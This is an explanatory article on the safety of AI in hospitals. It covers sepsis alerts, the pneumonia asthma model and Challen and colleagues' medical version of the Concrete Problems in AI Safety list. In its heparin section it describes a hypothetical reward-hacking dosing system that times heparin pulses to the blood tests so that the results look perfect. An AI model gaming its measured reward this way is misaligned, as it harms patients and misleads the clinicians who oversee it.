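# Safety of AI in hospitals: how clinical knowledge turns safety concepts into requirements

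## What does it mean for an AI system in a hospital to be safe?

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict which patients will get worse, read scans and photographs, suggest treatments and write notes. Most of these systems are clinical decision support, software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient and leaves the decision to the clinician. A few are autonomous medical systems, which make or carry out clinical decisions without a clinician approving each one. Older decision support follows rules that people wrote. Newer systems rely on machine learning, in which a program learns associations from large numbers of past cases, and even its developers may be unable to explain why it reached a given answer.

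Concern about safety has grown along with use. According to TechTarget's report *ECRI* (2026), the patient safety organisation ECRI ranked AI in diagnosis first among its ten patient safety concerns for 2026 because such tools, though they could improve diagnosis, could also lead to missed, late or wrong diagnoses.

Medicine defined safety long before it used AI. The World Health Organization's list of terms, in a copy from Hamad Medical Corporation, Qatar's public hospital group, defines patient safety as reducing the risk of unnecessary harm from health care "to an acceptable minimum". Every operation and drug carries some risk, so a system can be safe even if it sometimes errs. Under this definition, someone has to judge how much risk is acceptable, for which patients, and compared with what alternative.

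### Five kinds of system

The deterioration alert is the easiest to picture because hospitals had a version of it on paper. In the United Kingdom, nurses record a ward patient's heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure, oxygen level, temperature and level of consciousness at least every 12 hours. *SEND*, an account of one hospital's electronic charting software, explains that each value is converted to points using a lookup table. The total, called the early warning score, determines how soon the next observations are due. A machine-learning alert does a similar job with more inputs. For example, *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from observations and test results.

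An image reader classifies medical images by diagnosis. The same article discusses a program that classifies skin lesions in photographs as benign or malignant. A treatment recommender goes further and proposes what to do. In radiotherapy, for instance, software can use a cancer patient's CT scan and the records of earlier patients to recommend a radiation treatment that aims to limit damage to nearby organs.

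Language models, the technology behind chatbots, produce text. Some answer clinicians' questions or suggest diagnoses. Others write, such as the "ambient scribe", which listens to the conversation at the bedside and drafts the medical note. In the interview study *Clinician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes in the Intensive Care Unit*, one intensive care doctor thought a scribe could turn the team's structured ward-round discussion into a clear assessment and plan. The characteristic danger of language models is that fluent text can hide errors. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, warn that such text can leave out a critical alternative diagnosis, build on a false premise, or sound more certain than is justified.

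Finally, some systems act alone. An ordinary infusion pump drips a drug into a vein at the rate a nurse has set. Mark Sujan, a specialist in human factors (the study of how people and equipment work together), has used a test case in which an intensive care pump would adjust the rate by itself. More than 70% of hospital patients receive an infusion, according to Mamdani, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology*. As the title indicates, though, most uses of AI in these pumps are still only proposed.

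For safety, the main difference between these systems is how much human action is required before the output affects the patient. A deterioration alert has no effect until a nurse sees it, believes it and acts on it, whereas a pump that sets its own rate has already changed the dose by the time anyone looks. As less human action is required, the clinician's job shifts from deciding to supervising. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) compares this shift with the introduction of the autopilot, after which pilots missed warnings, trusted the automation too much and lost some of their manual skill until research, redesign and training addressed these problems.

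### Harm, hazard, risk and near miss

Safety work depends on distinguishing four terms, one of which is harm. Harm is injury to a patient, including injury from late or missing treatment. Injury of this kind is easy to overlook with software, because a system that produces no output appears to have done nothing. Medicine has long treated omissions as errors. *Overview of medical errors and adverse events* lists "errors of omission", unintentionally failing to do the right thing, alongside errors of commission.

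A hazard is a potential source of harm. Untreated low blood pressure, for example, is a hazard because it can lead to harm such as kidney damage. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity, so a rare fatal overdose and a frequent unnecessary blood test can both deserve attention.

The World Health Organization defines a near miss as an incident that did not reach the patient. If a treatment recommender proposes ten times the right dose of a blood thinner and the pharmacist strikes it out, that is a near miss. If the nurse gives the dose and the patient is unharmed, the World Health Organization calls it a no-harm incident. Usage varies. The *Overview* defines a near miss as any adverse event that resolves by itself or that someone neutralises before the consequences develop, which could include a dose the patient has already received. *Classification of patient-safety incidents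 in primary care* objects that the World Health Organization's scheme cannot separate incidents that carried no risk from those in which a timely intervention prevented injury.

The disagreement over labels matters in practice. If one alert pharmacist catches every wrong dose, the hospital records no harm, but the hazard is unchanged, and wrong doses will reach patients when she is on leave.

### Why accuracy is not safety

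Developers usually report how often a system is right. Three fractions describe this better than a single accuracy figure. For example, in a hypothetical ward of 1,000 patients, 20 will deteriorate within a day, and an alert sorts the patients as follows.

| | Will deteriorate | Will stay stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alert | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

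Sensitivity is the share of patients with the problem whom the system flags, here 16/20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the problem whom it does not flag, here 882/980, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 16/114, or about 14%. A nurse on this ward therefore answers roughly seven alerts to find one patient who is getting worse.

Positive predictive value depends on how many patients on the ward deteriorate, as well as on the software. If a hospital moves the same system to a unit where 200 patients in 1,000 deteriorate, and sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the system gives 160 correct alerts and 80 false ones, and its positive predictive value rises to 67%.

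Overall accuracy, the share of all patients whom the system sorts correctly, is 898 out of 1,000 on the original ward, or just under 90%. A system that never gave an alert would be 98% accurate, because 980 of the patients were going to be fine, but it would miss all 20 patients it was meant to find.

Even the better fractions don't measure what happens to the four patients without an alert. They may be in a high-dependency bay with continuous monitoring, where a nurse a few steps away sees the change within minutes. Or they may be recovering from surgery at two in the morning, with good scores at bedtime and no further observations due until after breakfast. The error rate is the same in both cases, but in the second a patient may die because of the missed alert. The consequences of false alarms vary just as much. A false alarm from a system that only advises sends a nurse down the corridor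 unnecessarily, while a pump that acts alone may give the patient an unneeded dose of a drug.

Safety also depends on who receives the output and whether they can use it. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a framework for clinicians, lists technically sound tools that fail because the warning comes too late, sits deep in the electronic record, or identifies a risk without offering any action that could still help the patient. Its claim that many more tools fail through bad implementation than through weak models is a judgement rather than a count of cases, but the mechanisms it describes are clear. Baydili and colleagues conclude that an evaluation has to connect the output to a defined user, a clinical decision, a later action and a measurable result.

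Comparing the skin lesion program with expert dermatologists on accuracy alone can mislead. Both had difficulty distinguishing benign from malignant pigmented lesions. Challen and colleagues point out that the dermatologists erred on the side of caution and called too many lesions malignant, which lowered their apparent accuracy. They did not do this with relatively benign conditions. They were cautious about melanoma because they knew that an unnecessary biopsy leaves a small scar, while a missed melanoma can kill. Challen and colleagues call software's failure to account for such differences "insensitivity to impact", and they want developers to train clinical systems to weigh the harm each kind of error causes. This remedy is sensible, but it requires deciding how many unnecessary biopsies are acceptable to avoid one missed melanoma, which developers cannot learn from a collection of labelled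 photographs.

### Two traditions of thinking about safety

Two bodies of work bear on such questions, and until recently they had little to do with each other.

AI safety researchers start from how models behave. They ask what a learned system will do when its inputs no longer resemble its training data, or when the target its designers set differs from what they wanted. They look for properties, such as robustness or human oversight, that are desirable in any system, whether it steers a car or doses a patient. Challen and colleagues applied this approach to medicine by adapting a list of problems that Dario Amodei and colleagues had drawn up for AI in general, including unfamiliar data and gaming of the target. At the time, they had only hypothetical examples of the problems that concern autonomous systems.

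Specialists in patient safety and safety engineering reason from hazards, systems of work and incidents. Engineers in this tradition treat safety as an emergent property, which means it depends on how people, equipment and procedures work together. Even an excellent sepsis alert is part of an unsafe system if no doctor is free to answer it on the ward at night. The handbook chapter *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that writing on AI has largely failed to incorporate decades of such lessons from earlier automation, while fields such as health care and aviation have done so.

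Others doubt that health care learned them so well. The white paper *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) says that when patient safety became a public cause around 2000, after the American report *To Err Is Human*, hospitals imported models that industry had developed between about 1965 and 1985. People using those models trace an accident to the part that failed, then repair it or put barriers around it, and they treat the front-line worker as one more fallible part. By then, according to the white paper, safety specialists outside health care were already finding the models inadequate for complex workplaces.

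Some evidence suggests that thinking about hospital AI still focuses too much on the technology. Patient Safety Learning's *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2022) summarises interviews in which patients, hospital staff, developers and regulators discussed an AI-based infusion pump for intensive care. The researchers concluded that the focus was on the technology and that a wider view of the system was needed. Interviews about a single device cannot establish this for the whole field, but the way healthcare AI has been tested also suggests it. Sujan, White and colleagues note that developers and researchers have evaluated most healthcare AI only on past records, and that in the few real-world trials, the combined performance of clinician and software generally improved less than the earlier results had suggested.

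Specialists in hospital safety and AI safety should learn from each other. A hospital risk manager who understands faulty pumps may have no category for a model that gives a confident, plausible but wrong answer, and AHRQ warns that existing incident reporting may not capture such failures.

### Work as imagined and work as done

The most useful idea that patient safety brings to AI is the distinction between work as imagined and work as done. Work as imagined is care as designers and protocols describe it. Work as done is care as staff carry it out, with the patients, colleagues and equipment they have that day. Hollnagel and colleagues attribute the gap to constantly changing conditions that no protocol can fully cover, rather than to indiscipline. In their view, care usually goes well because staff adjust to those conditions.

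*Impact of using data from electronic protocols in nursing performance management* describes a hospital where a protocol sets the interval between the observations that feed an early warning score, from 30 minutes for the highest scores to 12 hours for the lowest. Handheld devices show a white clock as the next observation approaches, then amber, then red. The protocol and these prompts represent the work as imagined. In practice, the timing of observations continued to vary with the hour of the day once the devices were in use, and the hospital needed a separate research project to find out why.

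Incomplete sets of observations can be more likely than complete ones to contain signs that a patient is deteriorating. *'Errors' and omissions in paper-based early warning scores* (Clifton, Clifton and colleagues, 2015) examined 16,795 sets of observations from 200 surgical patients in a large British teaching hospital. Of the incomplete sets, 15.1% contained values that should have triggered an alert, compared with 7.6% of the complete ones. The study covered only one hospital, which used paper charts, and the figures do not explain the association; perhaps nurses stopped charting to attend to a sick patient. Even so, a developer building a deterioration alert who discards incomplete records, or fills the gaps with normal values, may be removing or altering the records that were about twice as likely to contain a warning in this study.

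Some of the work clinicians do is never recorded. Sujan observes that when a nurse checks an infusion pump, she is also finding out how the patient is feeling. If the pump no longer needs checking, the patient loses that visit unless somebody notices. Writing notes may be similar. One doctor in the scribe study found it painful but said it "helps me to crystallize my thinking", so a scribe that writes the notes could also take away a chance to think.

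What staff routinely do is not always safe. A review of overstretched wards, *Patients and staff perspectives on hospital ward strain*, found that skipped breaks, overtime and covering for absent colleagues kept wards running in the short term while hiding how fragile they had become. Hollnagel and colleagues also go too far when they write that safety cannot be managed by constraining normal work. Mamdani and colleagues report that smart infusion pumps have reduced medication errors partly by standardising practice, which is a way of constraining it. The recommendation in Hollnagel and colleagues' white paper is milder, to combine the older methods with a study of how things go right.

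Telling a useful constraint from a dangerous one takes knowledge of the patients and the ward, which general principles for AI do not contain. For example, a principle may require that a deterioration alert be robust without specifying what it must be robust to. An engineer can test the alert against any missing value, but has to learn from someone else that a missing breathing rate in a drowsy patient on morphine matters more than a missing temperature in a patient about to go home. A principle may also require that an infusion pump work under human oversight without specifying who oversees it, how many other patients that person is looking after, or how many minutes they have to intervene before a wrong dose does harm.

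## What becomes of general AI safety concepts when they are applied to patients?

The list of problems that Challen and colleagues brought into medicine comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot to illustrate five ways a learning system can cause an accident, meaning unintended harm that results from poor design. The robot might knock over a vase because going around it takes longer (a negative side effect). If it earns a reward for seeing no mess, it might switch off its camera (reward hacking). Nobody has time to inspect every room closely, so it has to learn from signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible (scalable oversight). It might experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (unsafe exploration). And what it learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory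 floor (distributional shift).

Challen and colleagues kept all five problems and added six. They expected distributional shift, one of the original five, to matter soon, along with three of their additions: insensitivity to impact, black box decision-making and unsafe failure mode. They expected their other three additions, automation complacency, reinforcement of outmoded practice and self-fulfilling prediction, to follow in the medium term. They thought the other four original problems would arise only once medical systems learned continuously and acted on their own. For the nearer-term problems, they also wrote questions that hospital safety staff could ask a developer, such as whether anyone had tested the system in different places and populations.

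General AI safety concepts have additions for hospitals because a wrong recommendation can do more harm there than in an office. Amodei and colleagues thought that systems that only make recommendations usually have limited potential to cause harm. Most hospital AI only makes recommendations, but a wrong one can still lead staff to send a sick patient home.

### Problems that an engineer can partly see

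The concept of distributional shift, a mismatch between a system's training data and the patients or setting where it is used, applies to medicine almost unchanged. Challen and colleagues cite a program for reading eye scans that worked well on images from one scanner and poorly on images from another, until its developers added a step to make the images comparable. An engineer could find that fault without medical training.

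Other shifts are harder for people outside medicine to spot. The developers of the skin lesion program trained it on photographs of lesions that doctors had chosen to biopsy. In the general population, most lesions look different and most people are at lower risk, so Challen and colleagues expected the program to do worse there. Anticipating this requires knowing how patients end up in the clinic. Disease patterns also change, so hospitals have to keep monitoring a system after they start using it. In one study that Challen and colleagues describe, acute kidney injury became less common over the years and a model for predicting it gave more false alarms.

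A black box is a system whose reasoning nobody can inspect. For images, developers can map the areas that most influenced the answer, but Challen and colleagues found the problem harder to manage with other kinds of data. Winkler, Zsidai and colleagues (2025), in *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, point out that human decisions can be opaque too. However, a colleague can at least ask a surgeon what she was worried about.

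A system has an unsafe failure mode if it gives a prediction even when important data are missing or its confidence is low. The standard remedy is to have it decline to answer. Winkler and colleagues give the example of a program that looks for torn knee ligaments on scans and receives a scan of a knee containing metal from an earlier operation. They write that the program should pass the scan to a person, but that doing so too often leads to alarm fatigue, in which staff stop responding. Whether declining is safe depends on what happens next. A radiologist can read the knee scan the following morning, but if a deterioration alert declines to score a patient at night and shows nothing, the nurse may assume the patient is well.

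Challen and colleagues describe automation complacency as clinicians accepting a system's answer and no longer looking for evidence against it. Experiments on this automation bias go back decades. People are least likely to catch an error, they write, when the system has generally been reliable, when they are doing several things at once and when their shift is ending. These conditions are common on hospital wards in the evening. Complacency can also combine with other safety problems. For example, a program given an unfamiliar kind of lesion may report a low risk of cancer with high confidence, and a busy doctor may accept the result without checking it.

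### Putting a number on a missed melanoma

Insensitivity to impact, the problem with the skin lesion program, has the simplest mathematics of any item on the list. Elementary decision theory supplies a formula for weighing a miss against a false alarm, though Challen and colleagues do not give one.

Let p be the probability that a lesion is a melanoma. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive, here a needless biopsy, and C_FN the cost of a false negative, a missed melanoma. Correct decisions cost nothing. If the program flags the lesion, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP, because the biopsy is needless only if the lesion is benign. If it does not, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is therefore better when

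(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN, or, rearranged, p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a missed melanoma and a needless biopsy are equally bad, the threshold for a biopsy is a 50% probability of melanoma. A program built purely for accuracy uses this threshold, because it calls a lesion benign whenever benign is the more likely answer. If a dermatologist judges a missed melanoma to be 50 times as bad as a needless biopsy, the threshold falls to 1/51, or about 2%.

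Suppose a mole has a 5% chance of being a melanoma, and missing a melanoma is as harmful as 50 needless biopsies. Leaving the mole alone then has an expected harm of 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 needless biopsies, while doing a biopsy has an expected harm of 0.95. A program that maximizes accuracy would still leave the mole alone, and it would be right about 95 of 100 such moles.

The formula takes the ratio of 50 as given. With a ratio of 10 the threshold would be about 9%, and with a ratio of 200 about 0.5%. Data can help with parts of the question, such as how much a late diagnosis shortens life or how often a biopsy wound becomes infected, but no dataset shows how many scars are worth one death. A developer could work backwards from past biopsies to the threshold dermatologists seem to have used, but this would only copy their judgement, along with the influence of local habits, waiting lists and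 fear of being sued.

The ratio also varies from patient to patient. A 90-year-old man with severe heart failure may gain little from having an early melanoma found. A missed melanoma does less harm to a patient who is coming back in three months than to one whom no doctor will see again for years.

The formula works only if p is a true probability. Programs learn best from roughly equal numbers of diseased and healthy cases, so developers often rebalance their data, and Challen and colleagues warn that without a correction the program will over-diagnose the rare disease. Suppose that 2% of the lesions in a clinic are melanomas, but half of the training photographs showed melanomas. An uncorrected output of 50% then corresponds to a true probability of about 2%. A hospital that applied its 2% threshold to the uncorrected output would send patients for biopsy once the true probability reached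 about 0.04%.

### The pneumonia model that mistook good care for low risk

Sometimes the probability itself is misleading, even when it matches the data. In the mid-1990s, a large American project tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recount what happened. The most accurate models were neural networks, whose reasoning is hard to read. On one dataset they scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method. (The score is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.)

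The team also trained a less accurate program that wrote its findings as readable rules. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. According to the abstract of the AAAS talk *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers showed the rule to the project's doctors, who considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017) adds in lecture slides that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit could have sent these patients home because earlier asthma patients had survived in intensive care.

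The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, in which patients with asthma looked safe because they received prompt treatment. It could have corrected the networks for asthma, but it had no way of knowing what else they had learned. Perhaps pregnant women also looked safe because they were treated promptly. The team chose logistic regression instead. That model had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could see the number attached to asthma and change it.

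Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died. They used a newer kind of model that adds up separate graphs, one for each patient characteristic and a few for pairs of characteristics. The asthma pattern appeared again, and a clinician could delete or redraw its graph. The readable model scored 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression at 0.843, so in this case transparency did not reduce accuracy. The graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected the same explanation as for asthma but wanted to investigate before changing anything. They were right to be careful, because a graph cannot show whether a pattern comes from the disease or from the treatment.

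More testing on past records would not have exposed the fault. The asthmatic patients in the test data had also received intensive care, so the model's predictions for them were correct. The unrepaired pneumonia model suits a health insurer, but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment (Caruana, 2022). The insurer wants to know who will die given the usual care, while the admitting doctor is deciding whether to give that care.

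None of the eleven items quite covers this case, though self-fulfilling prediction comes closest. In Challen and colleagues' example, a system predicts a poor outlook for certain cancer patients, so doctors offer them palliative care instead of trying to cure them, and their deaths seem to confirm the prediction. The pneumonia model would instead have removed the care that had made its prediction true. Deaths among asthmatic patients might eventually have revealed that error, but the cancer patients' deaths would make the system look more accurate.

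Reinforcement of outmoded practice also occurs because the data record how doctors used to treat people. If a regulator withdraws a drug, a hospital can edit a system that follows written rules, but a system that learned from past prescriptions has no records of the replacement to learn from. A pharmacist who knows about the withdrawal also has to know that the software does not account for it.

### Heparin and the well-timed dose

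Challen and colleagues based hypothetical scenarios for the four remaining problems on a real study of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Too little heparin leaves the patient at risk of a clot, and too much can cause bleeding. Clinicians adjust the dose using a blood test called the activated partial thromboplastin time (aPTT), which measures how many seconds a sample takes to clot.

Nemati, Ghassemi and Clifford (2016), in *Optimal Medication Dosing from Suboptimal Clinical Examples*, used the records of 4,470 intensive care patients to train a program that recommends heparin doses. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions bring the most reward over time. They set the reward, r, as follows:

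r = 2 / (1 + e^(60 − aPTT)) − 2 / (1 + e^(100 − aPTT)) − 1

The score r is almost exactly 1 at an aPTT of 80 seconds, the middle of the target range. It is 0 at the limits of the range, 60 and 100 seconds, and close to −1 a few seconds outside them. The formula contains several clinical judgements. It gives 110 seconds and 200 seconds practically the same score, although blood clots far more slowly at 200 seconds. It also penalises too little heparin as heavily as too much, which would be wrong for someone who had brain surgery yesterday. The target range is also a judgement, and *Pharmacology of anticoagulants used in the treatment of venous thromboembolism* advises each institution to set its own because laboratories use different chemicals and instruments.

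In the study, reward was highest for patients whose actual doses had been closest to the program's recommendations. This is limited evidence because Nemati and colleagues measured success by the same aPTT formula and did not count clots or bleeds. The records also didn't show why clinicians had chosen each dose. The program learned only from old records, and it was intended for use where a clinician could overrule any dose.

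Challen and colleagues imagined a version that controls the heparin infusion itself and keeps learning. Its designers want steady protection against clots, but the reward depends on the aPTT, which is measured only when someone takes blood. This is usually done six hours after the infusion starts and every six hours after that. By trial and error, the system might learn that a pulse of heparin just before each test earns full reward.

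The drug's chemistry makes this possible. *Anticoagulant regimens for different therapeutic plasma exchange modes* reports that heparin acts within three to five minutes and that the amount in the blood falls by half in about 30 minutes. The target aPTT corresponds to roughly 0.3 to 0.7 units of heparin per millilitre of blood plasma, by one common method of measurement. In a simplified calculation, suppose each pulse brings the level to 0.6 just as the nurse draws blood.

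| Time since the test | Heparin level (units/mL) | In target range? | What the system records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | Yes | Good result, full reward |
| 30 minutes | 0.3 | Just | Nothing |
| 1 hour | 0.15 | No | Nothing |
| 2 hours | 0.04 | No | Nothing |
| Just under 6 hours | Almost 0 | No | Nothing |
| 6 hours, after the next pulse | 0.6 | Yes | Good result, full reward |

The chart shows perfect control, but with a drug half-life of 30 minutes, the patient has been in the target range for only 30 minutes of every six hours, or about 8% of the time. *Dilemmas in the Choice of Adequate Therapeutic Treatment* puts the half-life at 30 to 60 minutes depending on the dose, and at 60 minutes the patient would be in range 17% of the time. In kidney failure the half-life can reach three hours. The same trick would then keep the patient in range about half the time, so its danger would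 depend on the patient's kidney function.

An engineer could see from the formula that the reward is missing between tests. To foresee the pulses, someone also has to know how quickly heparin works and wears off, and that blood tests on the ward follow a timetable. Most importantly, they have to know that a test result represents the hours around it only if the infusion rate has been constant, an assumption so familiar that clinicians may not think to mention it. The six-hour wait exists because an infusion takes about that long to reach a steady level. If a system varies the rate freely, the result no longer reflects the patient's actual protection. Once a clinician has explained this, the engineer has several remedies, such as testing at unpredictable times or forbidding a dose change shortly before a test.

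The other scenarios have the same gap between a general warning and a usable rule. Careful control of the heparin infusion might have the negative side effect of delaying the patient's other medicines. Similarly, a ventilator might keep oxygen levels up today while damaging the lungs over the longer term. Unsafe exploration would be a system trying very large doses of heparin to see whether they bring the aPTT into range faster. Someone has to set the largest dose it may try, and that limit depends on the patient's risk of bleeding. Oversight would fail to scale if the system's new strategies needed inconveniently frequent and expensive blood tests, or if an insulin pump required its wearer to report everything he ate.

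### What has happened since 2019

Challen and colleagues called these four problems "merely theoretical in medicine", though researchers had already seen some of them in test environments. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) reports tests of two learning algorithms in small simulated worlds built to reveal such problems. Both algorithms became good at earning the visible reward but failed the tests in which that reward differed from what the designers wanted. This was expected, since neither had a mechanism for handling such a difference.

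In surgery, the safety problems of reinforcement learning still seem to be hypothetical for patients. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* (Shahid, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 220 studies published up to March 2026 and found no report of a robot acting autonomously on a living patient under a policy learned with this method. The review describes reward hacking as a persistent weakness of the method, yet fewer than 3% of the applied studies reported explicit safety constraints, formal verification or evaluation designed to meet regulations. It does not cover infusion pumps or ventilators. Winkler and colleagues (2025) still used a fictitious example to illustrate a badly chosen reward, in which a system recommends broad-spectrum antibiotics for everyone because it loses points only when it fails to cover an infection.

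Of the general safety concepts, negative side effects have come closest to affecting patients. A sepsis treatment program trained on past records recommended abrupt changes in the dose of a blood pressure drug. Clinicians avoid such changes because they can injure the patient. Researchers found the problem by examining the program's recommendations before any patient received them. Unsafe exploration cannot occur in a program that learns only from old records, because it never tries out treatments while learning. Oversight can demand too much staff time with any system whose every output a clinician has to check, even if the system is not autonomous and does not learn continuously.

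Researchers have also begun to guard against the weakness in the heparin reward by checking patient outcomes as well as the blood test. The review *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* describes a later heparin study that compared departures from the program's advice with the number of clotting and bleeding complications. *Optimizing warfarin dosing for patients with atrial fibrillation using machine learning* reports on a program that aims to keep patients on warfarin, another anticoagulant, within the target range. Its developers used data from 5,730 patients in a separate trial to examine how dosing in line with the program related to strokes, other clots and major bleeding, as well as to time in range. Both studies looked back at treatment that doctors had given, so neither shows what would happen if a program set the doses.

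### Omitted care, workload and consent

Some clinical concerns have no clear place on either list. The most serious is omitted care. Amodei and colleagues suggest limiting side effects by penalising a system for changing its surroundings, because the environment is already fairly good by human standards and a random change is more likely to make it worse. This reasoning holds for an office but not for a patient with untreated sepsis, who is already in a terrible state and will get worse unless someone intervenes. A treatment system built to prefer small effects could therefore withhold urgent care. Amodei and colleagues do recognise that stopping can be harmful, and give the example of someone carrying a heavy box. In intensive care, stopping an infusion that is keeping up a patient's blood pressure is dangerous for the same reason.

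The list includes workload only as the burden of supervising the system and omits the patients who wait while a nurse answers its alerts. The melanoma formula can also omit harm to other patients. With a threshold of 2%, a clinic accepts up to 50 needless biopsies to find one more melanoma. If the clinic has too few appointments, those biopsies delay other patients' appointments, and the harm from the delay counts only if somebody has included it in C_FP.

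Even a complete solution to the problem of safe exploration would not establish whether patients had consented. A hospital that lets a system vary heparin doses to improve the system's future performance is experimenting on its patients, even if every dose is within safe limits.

Medical ethics covers consent under autonomy, so a developer could look there for what the safety lists lack. But ethical principles need to be translated into requirements just as much as safety concepts do. *Responsible artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Ihaddouchen, Buijsman and colleagues, 2025) examined 673 publications on hospital AI, found by a search up to December 2023, against six principles that the World Health Organization published in 2021. The reviewers counted a principle as treated in depth if a paper gave it extended reasoning, illustrated it with examples or built it into the study itself.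 Equity met that standard in 49% of the papers, transparency in 45%, autonomy in 42%, and well-being and safety, which the World Health Organization treats as one principle, in 26%.

Only 44 of the publications described the development of a particular clinical system. Of these, 12 discussed autonomy in depth and five discussed well-being and safety in depth. Ihaddouchen and colleagues conclude that developers acknowledged the principles but rarely put them into practice. They do not count how many developers applied a principle, but that number can hardly exceed the number who treated one in depth, since a paper could meet that standard by discussion alone. The share of all hospital AI developers who apply the principles is probably lower still, because the search found only papers that mentioned ethics.

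Ihaddouchen and colleagues suggest that the guidance is too abstract for the people who build these systems because it was written for a broad audience. One developer did apply a principle, explainability, to a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. The team added a display of how much each measurement mattered to the prediction over time, which doctors can compare with what they know about the patient.

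## Why do systems that test well fail on the ward?

Sepsis is a natural target for prediction software. One in three patients who die in American hospitals has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, and treatment works best when it starts early. The early signs resemble those of many other illnesses, though clinicians can usually tell afterwards whether a patient had sepsis. Many hospitals have installed sepsis alerts, and researchers have checked several against what happened to the patients.

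### A sepsis alert in Michigan

More than half of American hospitals use electronic record software from Epic Systems. In 2018 the company released the Epic Sepsis Model, a formula that turns the data in a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100 and updates it several times an hour. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) calls it perhaps the most widely implemented machine-learning model in health care.

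In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on their own hospital's patients. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reports that the study covered 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. The researchers measured how well the model ranked patients using the area under the curve (AUC), the same score that Caruana and colleagues used for the pneumonia models. Random ranking would score 0.5. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers measured 0.63.

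The hospital's alert fired at a score of 6. According to NEJM Journal Watch, a service that summarises medical research, about 7% of the patients (2,552) had sepsis, and the model missed 67% of them. The model still produced alerts for nearly 7,000 patients, almost one in five, and only 12% of those alerts were correct.

The 12% follows from three other numbers:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

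Sensitivity was 33%, since the model missed 67% of cases. Prevalence was 2,552 out of 38,455, or 6.6%. Specificity can be worked out from the number of alerts. About 840 of the nearly 7,000 alerts were for patients with sepsis, which leaves roughly 6,100 false alarms among the 35,903 stays without sepsis. That is 17%, so specificity was about 83%. The calculation is then

(0.33 × 0.066) / (0.33 × 0.066 + 0.17 × 0.934) = 0.022 / 0.181 = 12%.

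The denominator, 0.181, is the share of all stays with an alert. Most of these stays had false alarms because there were 14 stays without sepsis for every stay with it. Even if the model had caught every case at the same specificity, only 29% of its alerts would have been correct. Raising specificity to 95% instead would have brought that to 32%, even with two thirds of the cases still missed.

Epic disputed the conclusion in a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said that each health system has to set its own threshold to balance missed cases against false alarms. It also said that the model is meant to find patients whose sepsis is hard to recognise, and that it would probably have identified 183 of them in Michigan. Epic is right that the threshold is a local choice, but changing it reduces one kind of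 error only by increasing the other. With an AUC of 0.63, no threshold balances the two well.

### What counts as sepsis, and who notices it first

Part of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's came from the reference standard, the judgement used to mark a system's output right or wrong. No single test confirms sepsis. Epic's developers identified cases from hospital bills and dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, objected that billing habits vary between hospitals and that clinicians miss sepsis. A model trained this way learns to predict which patients clinicians will recognise as septic, and when.

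Dutta and colleagues measured how much the definition matters. They ran a later version of Epic's model on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts in 2024 as a shadow deployment, in which the software scores live patients but clinicians don't see the results. They then evaluated the same scores against three standard definitions, each at a threshold that balanced misses against false alarms.

| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUC | Positive predictive value | Median warning time |
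|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

Every row used the same patients and software, but the number of cases varied by a factor of more than two. The definition with the highest AUC also had the fewest cases, so it did not have the highest share of correct alerts.

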